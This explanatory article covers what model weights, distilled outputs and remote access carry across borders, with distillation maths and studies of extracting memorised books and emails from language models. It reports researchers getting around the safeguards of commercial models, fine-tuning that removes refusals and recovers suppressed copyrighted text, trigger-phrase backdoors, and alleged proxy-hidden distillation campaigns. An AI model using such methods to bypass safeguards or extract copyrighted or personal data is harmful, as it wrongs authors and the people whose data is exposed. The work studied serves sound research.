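# What Crosses a Border When Model Weights or Distilled Outputs Are Exported

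## The three routes: weight file, outputs and remote access

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model built in one country can reach people in another by three routes. Its owner can send or publish the model's file. Someone can collect text that the model has generated and use it to train a different model abroad. Or the owner can keep the model at home and let foreign customers use it over the internet. In everyday speech all three are exports, though US law has its own definition. Regulators and courts have had to consider what each route carries, because models contain some material that they restrict.

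### Tokens, weights and training

A model handles text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the length of an English token as roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 128,256 entries in the vocabulary of Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download.

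The model is a neural network, made up of layers of connected units that each do a simple calculation. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Given some text, the program combines it with the weights through many multiplications and additions to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

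Developers produce the weights by training the network. In pre-training, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical questions or polite refusals of harmful requests, and costs far less. The finished weights don't include a separate copy of the training text, and how much of that text someone can recover from them has to be measured.

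### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), though they credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. They wanted to avoid the expense of running a large model by training a small one to copy it, since the copy may do nearly as well. They noticed that a teacher's probabilities for wrong answers are informative. An image classifier given a picture of a BMW may assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". A student trained on those probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalises that it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

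Soft distillation uses all of these probabilities. For a language model it goes as follows:

1. Run the teacher over a stretch of text and record its probability for every possible next token.
2. Run the student over the same text and record its probabilities.
3. Measure the gap between the two sets.
4. Adjust the student's weights to narrow the gap, and move on to more text.

The text can come from anywhere, since the teacher contributes only the probabilities. One difficulty is that a good teacher is often so sure of its answer that everything else is close to zero and hardly affects the training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened the probabilities with a number called the temperature, *T*. If the model's score for token *i* is *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability at temperature *T* is

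$$P^{(T)}(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". For simplicity, suppose also that the vocabulary holds only "Paris", "Lyon" and "carrot", with scores of 6, 2 and −2. At the normal temperature of 1, their probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At a temperature of 4, they are about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the difference between the teacher's probabilities for "Lyon" and "carrot" is now large enough to learn from.

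The gap in step 3 is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they part. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, write the quantity that the student's training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = T^2 \sum_{i=1}^{V} P^{(T)}_{\text{teacher}}(i)\,\log\frac{P^{(T)}_{\text{teacher}}(i)}{P^{(T)}_{\text{student}}(i)}$$

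where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The factor *T*² is there because a higher temperature shrinks the size of each adjustment by about that much. It matters when developers add a second term that rewards the student for getting the true answer right, as they often do, since without it every change of temperature would upset the balance between the two.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits. Their large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the same small network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images, so it could learn what a 3 looks like only from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits. It still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after the researchers corrected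 a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. They chose the correction using the test results, which inflates the 98.6% figure but not the 87%.

Hard distillation does without the probabilities. The teacher generates text, and the student trains on it exactly as it would on text from a book. If the teacher's text is a sequence of tokens *x̂*<sub>1</sub> to *x̂<sub>n</sub>*, the student minimises

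$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_{\text{student}}(\hat{x}_t \mid \hat{x}_1, \ldots, \hat{x}_{t-1})$$

which is the ordinary next-token loss: it is small when the student gives high probability to each token that the teacher actually produced. In the example above, the student would receive the word "Paris" and nothing about Lyon or carrots.

Kim and Rush (2016) introduced this version for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. Ideally, their student would have matched the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences, but the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so they could not sum over them all. Instead, they trained the student on one sentence for each input, the most likely one they found by searching the teacher's possible outputs. In German-to-English translation, that sentence accounted for only about 1.3% of the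 teacher's total probability. Even so, students trained this way did better from English to German than students that matched the teacher's word-by-word probabilities, and about as well from Thai to English. Translation may be a favorable case, because the source sentence limits what a good output can be.

Outsiders mostly have to use the hard form, because the companies that sell access to leading models tend to return text without token probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents one way of connecting to its Claude models, lists requests for these probabilities as "ignored". Developers' forum posts suggest that other firms restrict them too. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an OpenAI error message refusing such requests for reasoning models, and in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* a user reports getting none from two recent Google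 models, though an older one had supplied them. OpenAI also withholds some of the text, because its reasoning models work through a problem in tokens that it bills to the customer but does not show as part of the answer.

Some methods fall in between. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, so the student is corrected on its own mistakes, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) explains. This normally requires the teacher's probabilities. *SODA* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them, in which a third model learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student trains to get a better score from that model. When only the teacher's text is available, plain fine-tuning on it is still the standard method.

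Synthetic data is training data that a model has written, rather than data collected from people or the world. The text used in hard distillation is synthetic data. Borkar and colleagues, for example, gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each of a million web passages and had it write the next 206. Soft distillation doesn't need synthetic data, because the student can match the teacher's probabilities on human writing. If a company trains a new model on a synthetic dataset it bought or downloaded, that model becomes a student of the model that wrote the data, even if the company didn't intend to imitate it.

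### What the receiver holds afterwards

Whoever receives a weight file has the complete model and can run, copy or alter it. Most open-weight releases, which anyone may download, leave out the training data and the training code, so the receiver cannot repeat the training but can use the model without doing so. Fine-tuning the copy can remove its refusals. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights already released. Websites that host the file can take it down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy can post it elsewhere. Weights can also be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed public case was known up to December 2025. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest models need a great deal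 of computing power and skill to run, so the people who can use their weight files are mostly well resourced.

A receiver of outputs holds a body of text and, as with a weight file, keeps it whatever the provider does next. But the text can't be run as a model. Someone must use it to train another model, which requires having that model and the computers to train it on. The result is a new model with its own weights, which may have acquired much or little of the behavior of the model that produced the text.

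Remote access gives the receiver a service, while the weights stay on the provider's machines, even when customers can fine-tune their own version. The provider can refuse requests, watch for abuse, or withdraw the model. For example, OpenAI's developer documentation gave its gpt-5.1-codex model a shutdown date of 23 July 2026. The customer and the computers can be in different countries, which makes remote access the hardest of the three routes to assign to a location.

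The routes also overlap. Whoever has the weights can generate unlimited outputs, read every probability for soft distillation, and sell remote access to others. Remote access becomes the outputs route when a customer saves the answers and trains on them. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege that six Chinese firms did this, taking billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges, partly through proxy services that hid where the requests came from. One of the six, Z.AI, co-wrote the risk framework by Tse and colleagues. The agencies call distillation itself a legitimate and useful technique.

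### An example of scale

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Llama 3.3 70B is slightly larger, and jsulz's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-bigtensor* on Hugging Face lists 70.6 billion weights. Storing each weight less precisely makes the file smaller but lowers quality somewhat. mradermacher's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-GGUF* includes versions of 38.3 and 26.4 gigabytes. The other sizes below follow from the model's vocabulary, Meta's training data of at least 15 trillion tokens, and a rate of four characters per token at one byte per character.

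| Item | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | 70.6 billion × 2 bytes | 141 gigabytes |
| One billion tokens of output | 1 billion × 4 bytes | 4 gigabytes |
| All next-token probabilities for that output | 1 billion × 128,256 × 2 bytes | 257 terabytes |
| Training text | 15 trillion × 4 bytes | 60 terabytes |

A billion tokens is a million answers of about 750 words each, and takes up a thirty-fifth as much space as the weights. Either would fit on a pocket drive. Useful sets of outputs can be much smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. If each example were 5,000 tokens long, the set would be 20 megabytes, small enough to email.

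The probabilities take up about 64,000 times as much space as the text they belong to. That ratio overstates how much more a student model can learn from them, because nearly all are close to zero, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that developers can save space by keeping only the scores of the most likely tokens. The training text is over 400 times the size of the weight file. That leaves less than a tenth of a bit of storage for each training token, so the file cannot hold all of the training text word for word, though it could still contain many particular passages.

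### Four kinds of content

Particular texts are passages somebody wrote, such as a chapter of a novel or a file of program code. The objection usually comes from the copyright owner, and the usual test is a word-for-word comparison. Borkar and colleagues, for instance, prompt a model with 50 tokens from its training data and count the passage as memorised only if the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly.

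Personal data is information about an identifiable person. A model can disclose it by reproducing a memorised passage or by conveying the same information in new wording, such as a description of a named person's illness.

A capability is what a model can do on a class of tasks, such as finding flaws in software it has not seen before. Searching for copied text will not detect a capability because no single passage contains it, so testers give the model new problems. Most national security concerns are about capabilities.

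Behavioural traits are tendencies in how a model responds. A model may refuse certain requests, lean towards one side on political questions, or behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Anyone who does not know the phrase can easily miss this last kind of trait.

Anyone who runs the weight file has the model, including its capabilities and traits, but it is an open question how many texts and personal details they can recover from it. With outputs, very little about what they carry is obvious in advance. The size of the dataset is a poor guide, since a phone number takes only about ten bytes. Its apparent subject is also a poor guide if a student model can learn to recognise a digit that was missing from its training images.

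## How much training text a weight file holds

A weight file is too small to hold all of the training text word for word, but it does hold some passages. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data, and extraction means getting the model to output them. Researchers usually measure memorisation by attempting extraction. An attempt can miss passages the model has memorised, so the results tend to be lower limits.

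### Testing for a memorised passage

In the usual test, which Borkar and colleagues used, researchers prompt a model with 50 tokens of training text, called the prefix, and count the passage as extracted if the model reproduces the next 50 tokens exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes this format as common. Carlini and colleagues pioneered this work in 2021, when they recovered individual training passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, according to *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026).

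Most of these tests use greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable next token. The same prefix then produces the same continuation every time, so each passage gets a single yes or no. But many commercial services pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a user who asks twice can get two different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore calculated how likely the correct continuation is. For a passage *z* of 100 tokens, that probability is the product of the probabilities of the last 50:

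$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

The model supplies all 50 numbers in one pass over the passage, so the researcher doesn't have to generate any text. The chance of seeing the correct continuation at least once in *n* attempts is then

$$1 - (1 - p_z)^n$$

One example shows how the greedy test goes wrong. A 12-billion-weight model from the Pythia family, which researchers built for studies of this kind, ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row, then ranked the 37th second. Greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token instead, the text drifted away from the original, and the model failed the test. If the model had produced the correct 37th token, all the remaining correct tokens would have ranked first. With random picking, it produced the whole continuation 16.2% of the time, so a user would need about six attempts on average. The probability of at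 least one success is 83% in ten attempts and 95% in 17.

Hayes and colleagues ran both tests on 10,000 emails from Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from a model with 2.8 billion weights, while random sampling could extract up to 9.04%, given enough attempts. For the 12-billion-weight model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The greedy test can also overstate how much someone could extract by random sampling with only a few attempts. To match the greedy result on the smaller model with 99.9% certainty of getting each email, a user would need more than 169 attempts per email.

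### How much a model could store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random tokens to measure how much a model can memorise. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting it by storing it.

Their vocabulary had 2,048 tokens, all equally likely, which means that each token carries 11 bits of information and each 64-token sequence carries 704. They then worked out how many bits someone would need to write down the same sequences with the trained model's predictions as an aid. The saving is the amount the model has memorised. For *N* sequences of *S* tokens and a vocabulary of *V*, it is

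$$\text{bits memorised} = N S \log_2 V + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 P(x_i)$$

where *P*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability the model gives to sequence *i*. If the model has learned nothing, the two terms cancel out. If it is certain of every sequence, the second term is zero and it has memorised everything.

As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the total amount the models memorized rose and then levelled off. In models of 100,000 to 20 million weights, this maximum was nearly proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Most of these models used 16 bits to store each weight. Doubling that to 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

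Applying the 3.6-bit figure to a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, roughly the size of Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 model, gives the following:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | 8 billion × 2 bytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Capacity for memorised content | 8 billion × 3.6 bits | 3.6 gigabytes |
| Training text | 15 trillion × 4 bytes | 60 terabytes |
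| Capacity per training token | 28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion | 0.002 bits |

The training text is nearly 17,000 times larger than the model's capacity, but the model could still contain a book. A novel of 75,000 words is about 100,000 tokens, or 400 kilobytes, so 3.6 gigabytes would hold 9,000 such novels without compression. A thousand novels stored in full would make up less than a thousandth of one percent of the model's training tokens, so they would barely affect an average over the whole training set.

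The 3.6-bit figure is uncertain, and other measurements are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per weight for models that saw each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit for models that saw it 100 times. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports 0.5 to 1 bit, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits in an experiment with random labels. These studies used different tasks and amounts of training, which probably explains much of the spread. At 1 bit per weight, the model above could still hold 2,500 novels.

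A more serious problem is that the figure comes from small models trained on random tokens. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that models differ in how they compress their training data. A model trained on real text also uses its weights for more than memorising. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with ordinary web text, their models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorised less as they learned patterns that many passages share. So 3.6 gigabytes is best read as a rough ceiling for the 8-billion-weight model. Finding out what a particular model holds requires testing it on particular works.

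### Whole books in open-weight models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used in training its Llama models. They picked half of the 200 at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who had sued Meta.

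For each book, they calculated the probability that the model would produce a 50-token passage given the 50 tokens before it, then moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. This standard is demanding, since a model that gave every token a probability of about 87% would only just meet it. Their main result for each book is its coverage, the share of its characters in at least one extracted passage.

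Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of about 0.6% on passages drawn at random from Books3, but its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96.3%. These figures are compatible because 0.6% of Books3 is as much text as 1,200 average books. The table below shows how coverage changes as the required probability rises, for that novel and for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the lawsuit.

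| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

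Most of the 200 books, like *Sandman Slim*, had coverage below 2% even in Llama 3.1 70B. Some had intermediate coverage, such as Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, at 49.1% in that model. Coverage of the same book was 3.9% and 5.8% in models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The result also depends on how much of the book the researchers supply. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For other books, coverage stayed low whatever the prefix length.

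The test keeps prompting the model with the book's own text, so high coverage doesn't by itself mean that anyone could get a readable book out of the model. But when given just the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the copy scored 0.992, and most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers call this an extreme case.

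### Books from commercial services

Companies that sell remote access to a model can train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text and can filter its output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such services between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They tried thirteen books, most of which they knew Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorised. In their main experiments, they supplied only a sentence or two from the opening of each book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the request, but the researchers first had to get around the safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

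The services return only text, so the researchers could not calculate probabilities. They compared the output with the book and counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched closely and came in the right order. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Service | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
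| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

For comparison, the longest passage that Nasr and colleagues extracted from an earlier version of ChatGPT in 2023 was slightly over 4,000 characters, or several hundred words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and for one of the thirteen books no service gave a usable response. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each service and mostly report the best run, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and the researchers recovered more when they started afresh at each later chapter, so its 4% reflects refusals as well as what is in the weights.

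### Could the match be a coincidence?

A match with a book proves memorisation only if the model could not easily have produced the same words in another way. Some phrases are so predictable that any good model would write them. A prompt may also reveal the words. For example, a chatbot can repeat a sentence that a user quotes in the prompt, even if the novel it comes from was not in the training data.

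Morris and colleagues press this objection. They trained small models on carefully deduplicated web text, then tested them on that text and on similar text the models had never seen. When the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from both at almost the same rate. They conclude that general skill at predicting text explains every successful extraction in this setting.

The usual control for an extraction test is to run it on text the model cannot have memorised. Hayes and colleagues tried this with 10,000 unseen emails. Even with a very large number of attempts, and counting any email with a one-in-ten chance of appearing, they extracted less than 1%, compared with more than 5% of the training emails. Cooper and colleagues tested the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations,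 they found nothing that met their standard for extraction. In the one novel they describe in detail, no original passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model completed only famous quotations in the book, including passages from the King James Bible.

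Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a claim of memorisation needs a comparison with similar text from outside the training data. The model must give the passage a higher probability than anything in the comparison text, or than all but a small, stated share of it. To show the danger of skipping this comparison, they use a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a given sentence. The method worked with Llama 2 13B on a famous saying by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it worked equally well on something a basketball player said in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained.

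The main experiment used OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. It tested 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training data ends and 5,000 from after. When the model had to produce only the next 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that was actually in the training data. Longer passages therefore make it much easier to distinguish extraction from prediction, and the book studies above use passages that are long enough.

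These results conflict less with those of Morris and colleagues than the two sides' language suggests. A small model probably doesn't memorise an average passage it sees once, but a large model may well memorise a bestseller that is copied and quoted many times online. Morris and colleagues had removed that kind of repetition from their data. In their 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues also suspect that some of the text Morris and colleagues treated as unseen had near-copies in the training data, which would make the two rates look more alike than they should.

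Without a suitable comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the text a model reproduces was memorised. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels, then prompted them with summaries of passages from other books. They reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper rejects that figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) because it counts any match of five words or more, anywhere in the book, in any of 100 responses to each summary. The summaries contain characters, events and some of the author's wording, so a capable model could produce many short matches without having memorised anything. In 24 of the 243 results, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no response matched its passage for more than 20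 words in a row.

Cooper is an author of the Hayes, Ahmed and two Cooper studies described here and favours their measures, so he is not neutral. But the breakdown in a revised version of the Liu paper largely supports him. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the matching text was in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% in runs of more than 50. Their added controls compare the test books with unrelated books, which can show how often common phrases match by chance, but not how much a summary of the passage reveals. Running the same test on books published after the models' training would come closer to measuring that.

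Cooper does accept the long matches as real extraction. One ran to more than 460 words, which no summary could have supplied. With GPT-4o, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. These results, from a separate group of researchers, are evidence that commercial models have memorised long stretches of some books.

### What makes a model memorise a passage

Repetition in the training data has the clearest effect on how much a model memorises. The rate of memorisation rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. *Merlin* (2026) credits this finding to Carlini and colleagues, and cites other work in which removing duplicates cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. Deleting exact copies doesn't remove all memorisation, because a slightly altered copy contributes about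 80% as much as an exact one. *Position* (2026) notes that when a model seems to have memorised something after one exposure, it has often just filled in a standard template or a common pattern.

Larger models memorise more. Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that the memorisation rate rises with the logarithm of model size, according to *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026). In the email experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the greedy rate was 0.76% for a model with 1 billion weights, 1.3% for 2.8 billion and 3.07% for 12 billion. This trend appears across many passages but can fail for a single book. Pythia 12B had memorised slightly more of *Sandman Slim* at the 50% level than Llama 3.1 70B, a model nearly six times its size. Training choices matter too, since newer Llama models generally memorised more of a given book than older ones of similar size.

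Rare strings, such as an unusual surname or a phone number, are harder to store than ordinary prose, because a model can already predict most of a common phrase from its general knowledge of English. By the measure of Morris and colleagues, learning a token to which general knowledge would have given a probability of 90% adds at most 0.15 bits of memorisation, while a random token from their vocabulary adds 11. But the model can predict a rare string only by storing it, and training adjusts the weights more strongly when the correct token was improbable, so the model learns the string with enough repetition. Hayes and colleagues found that, among phone numbers that appeared several times in Pythia's training data, extraction rates rose with the number of appearances. The strings most at risk are thus rare in the language but frequent in the training data, such as a phone number in the signature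 of every email someone sends.

### What the weights reveal that a service can hide

Someone with the weight file can calculate the exact probability of any passage, which can reveal memorised text that the model would almost never output. Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later Dan Brown book that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. Their threshold for memorisation was the probability of the most probable original passage in the later book. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage. Across the books they tested, the thresholds were between 10<sup>−27</sup> and 10<sup>−21</sup>. A user making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability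 of 10<sup>−21</sup>. A customer who receives only text could never find out that such a passage is in the weights. This may not matter for most practical purposes, but it could matter to the legal question of whether a weight file contains a copy.

Anyone who holds the weights can also undo the training that makes a model refuse. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in two versions, one only pre-trained and one tuned to follow instructions. On the five-word measure of Liu and colleagues, coverage reached 92% in the first version and between 10.5% and 24.5% in the second. After they fine-tuned the second version on novels by Haruki Murakami, its coverage of books by other authors rose to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The measure inflates all these figures, but the pre-trained version also produced a match of 2,680 words. Instruction tuning had evidently suppressed much of the text without removing it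 from the weights. Some customers with remote access can do the same, because OpenAI and Google sell fine-tuning as a service, and Liu and colleagues used it to get long passages out of GPT-4o and Gemini.

A provider can respond in ways that the publisher of a weight file cannot. It can limit the number of attempts, block answers, or withdraw the model. Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a notice that it had blocked a recitation. Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results in September 2025, and by the end of November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its Claude app. Hugging Face users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B 105,029 times in May 2025 alone, and anyone who kept a copy still has nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in its weights.

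## Whether training text passes from teacher to student

A weight file can contain whole books, but a company that trains on another company's outputs never receives the file. Its student model can learn a passage from the teacher's training data only if some trace of it appears in the teacher's answers or probabilities. For this reason, some developers use distillation to protect privacy. They train a teacher on sensitive data, train a student to imitate it on public text, and release only the student.

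### Student and teacher trained on the same passages

Borkar and colleagues made a teacher by fine-tuning a Pythia model with 12 billion weights on one million web passages of 256 tokens each. They then trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model on the same passages. They trained the baseline to predict the text in the ordinary way and the student by soft distillation from the teacher. Finally, they tested all three models for memorisation with the usual 50-token prompts.

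The teacher reproduced 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The student also predicted unseen text slightly better than the baseline, so its lower reproduction rate was not simply a result of learning less.

Even a low total could include passages that the student got from the teacher, but the student reproduced only 18 (0.9%) of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. Of the 706 passages the student memorised, the teacher and the baseline had both memorised 676. These were mostly repetitive texts that a file-compression program can shrink a great deal. Which passages are easy to memorise depends on the model family, however, since Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models had no memorised passages in common.

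The other experiments gave the same ranking but differed in how much the student shared with the teacher alone:

| Models and training text | Teacher | Baseline | Student | Share of the student's memorised passages that the teacher had and the baseline lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, web pages | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 2.5% |
| Pythia, Wikipedia | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% | 9% |
| OLMo-2, web pages | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% | 13% |
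| Qwen-3, web pages | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% | 27% |

The main experiment is therefore the most favourable of the four. For Qwen-3, 27% is about 700 passages, but that is only 2% to 3% of what the teacher alone had memorised.

Borkar and colleagues say soft distillation reduces memorisation because it lets the student stay uncertain about text that is hard for a small model to predict, whereas ordinary training pushes the model towards 100% probability for the token that came next. This can't be the whole explanation, because a teacher that has memorised a passage gives nearly 100% probability to each token, and matching that is almost the same task as ordinary training. The temperature probably matters too. The main experiment used a temperature of 2, which flattens the teacher's probabilities, and the student memorised less at higher temperatures.

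Before training the student, the researchers could also predict which passages it would memorise, using only how well the teacher predicted each passage and how compressible it was. The method caught every memorised passage in the test, with few false alarms. But memorised passages made up a quarter of the test set, compared with seven in ten thousand in the full dataset. At the same error rate, screening the full million passages would discard about 2,000 harmless ones along with the 706 memorised ones, which is a small loss. When the researchers removed the 706 and repeated the distillation, the student memorised only four passages.

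### Why hard distillation passes on more

For hard distillation, the same teacher wrote a continuation of each passage from its first 50 tokens, and a new student trained on these continuations. This student also memorised 0.07% of the original passages, but these included 50 that the teacher had memorised and the baseline had not, compared with 18 under soft distillation.

Borkar and colleagues did not test the reason directly, but their set-up suggests one. They generated the synthetic data from the same 50-token openings that they used to test for memorisation, so whenever the teacher had memorised a passage, it wrote the genuine next 50 tokens into the student's training data. About 3,300 of the million synthetic texts contained such a copy. The student was trained to predict each exact token in these copies, as in any other text, whereas soft distillation used flattened probabilities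 that favoured the exact tokens less strongly.

The student reproduced 723 of those 3,300 passages (more than a fifth). Most were easy ones that the baseline had also memorised. Still, the figure suggests that hard distillation protects training data mainly because the teacher seldom writes it out. When the teacher does, the student has a fair chance of memorising it.

In all these experiments, the student saw at least part of the teacher's training text. The soft-distilled student read the passages in full, and the hard-distilled student read the first 50 tokens of each. A foreign company that buys access to a model would normally have neither. The results show that distillation leads to less memorisation than training on the same data directly, but they don't show what a student learns when it sees only the teacher's outputs. In the closest test, the teacher had trained on the 706 removed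 passages but the student had not. The student memorised only four passages, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers tested it on the removed ones.

### Conflicting results

In *From Teacher to Student*, Singh (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with three kinds of distillation. The teacher was a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions and answers from Dolly, a dataset written by employees of the software company Databricks. The students again trained on the same data as the teacher. The table gives the share of sampled answers that each student reproduced exactly. The last column shows a form of soft distillation that penalises the student for giving high probability to tokens that have low probability under the teacher.

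| Student's weights | Ordinary fine-tuning | Soft distillation | Hard distillation | Reverse-KL distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 million | 52.3% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| 340 million | 43.3% | 14.0% | 13.4% | 7.5% |
| 120 million | 33.0% | 10.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |

Distillation reduced memorisation in every case, as in the Meta experiments. But for the largest student, soft distillation reduced it very little, and hard distillation reduced it more. Memorisation rates were also hundreds of times higher than in the Meta experiments, probably in part because the dataset was a hundredth of the size. The study covered only one dataset and one model family, which is too little to establish which method is safer.

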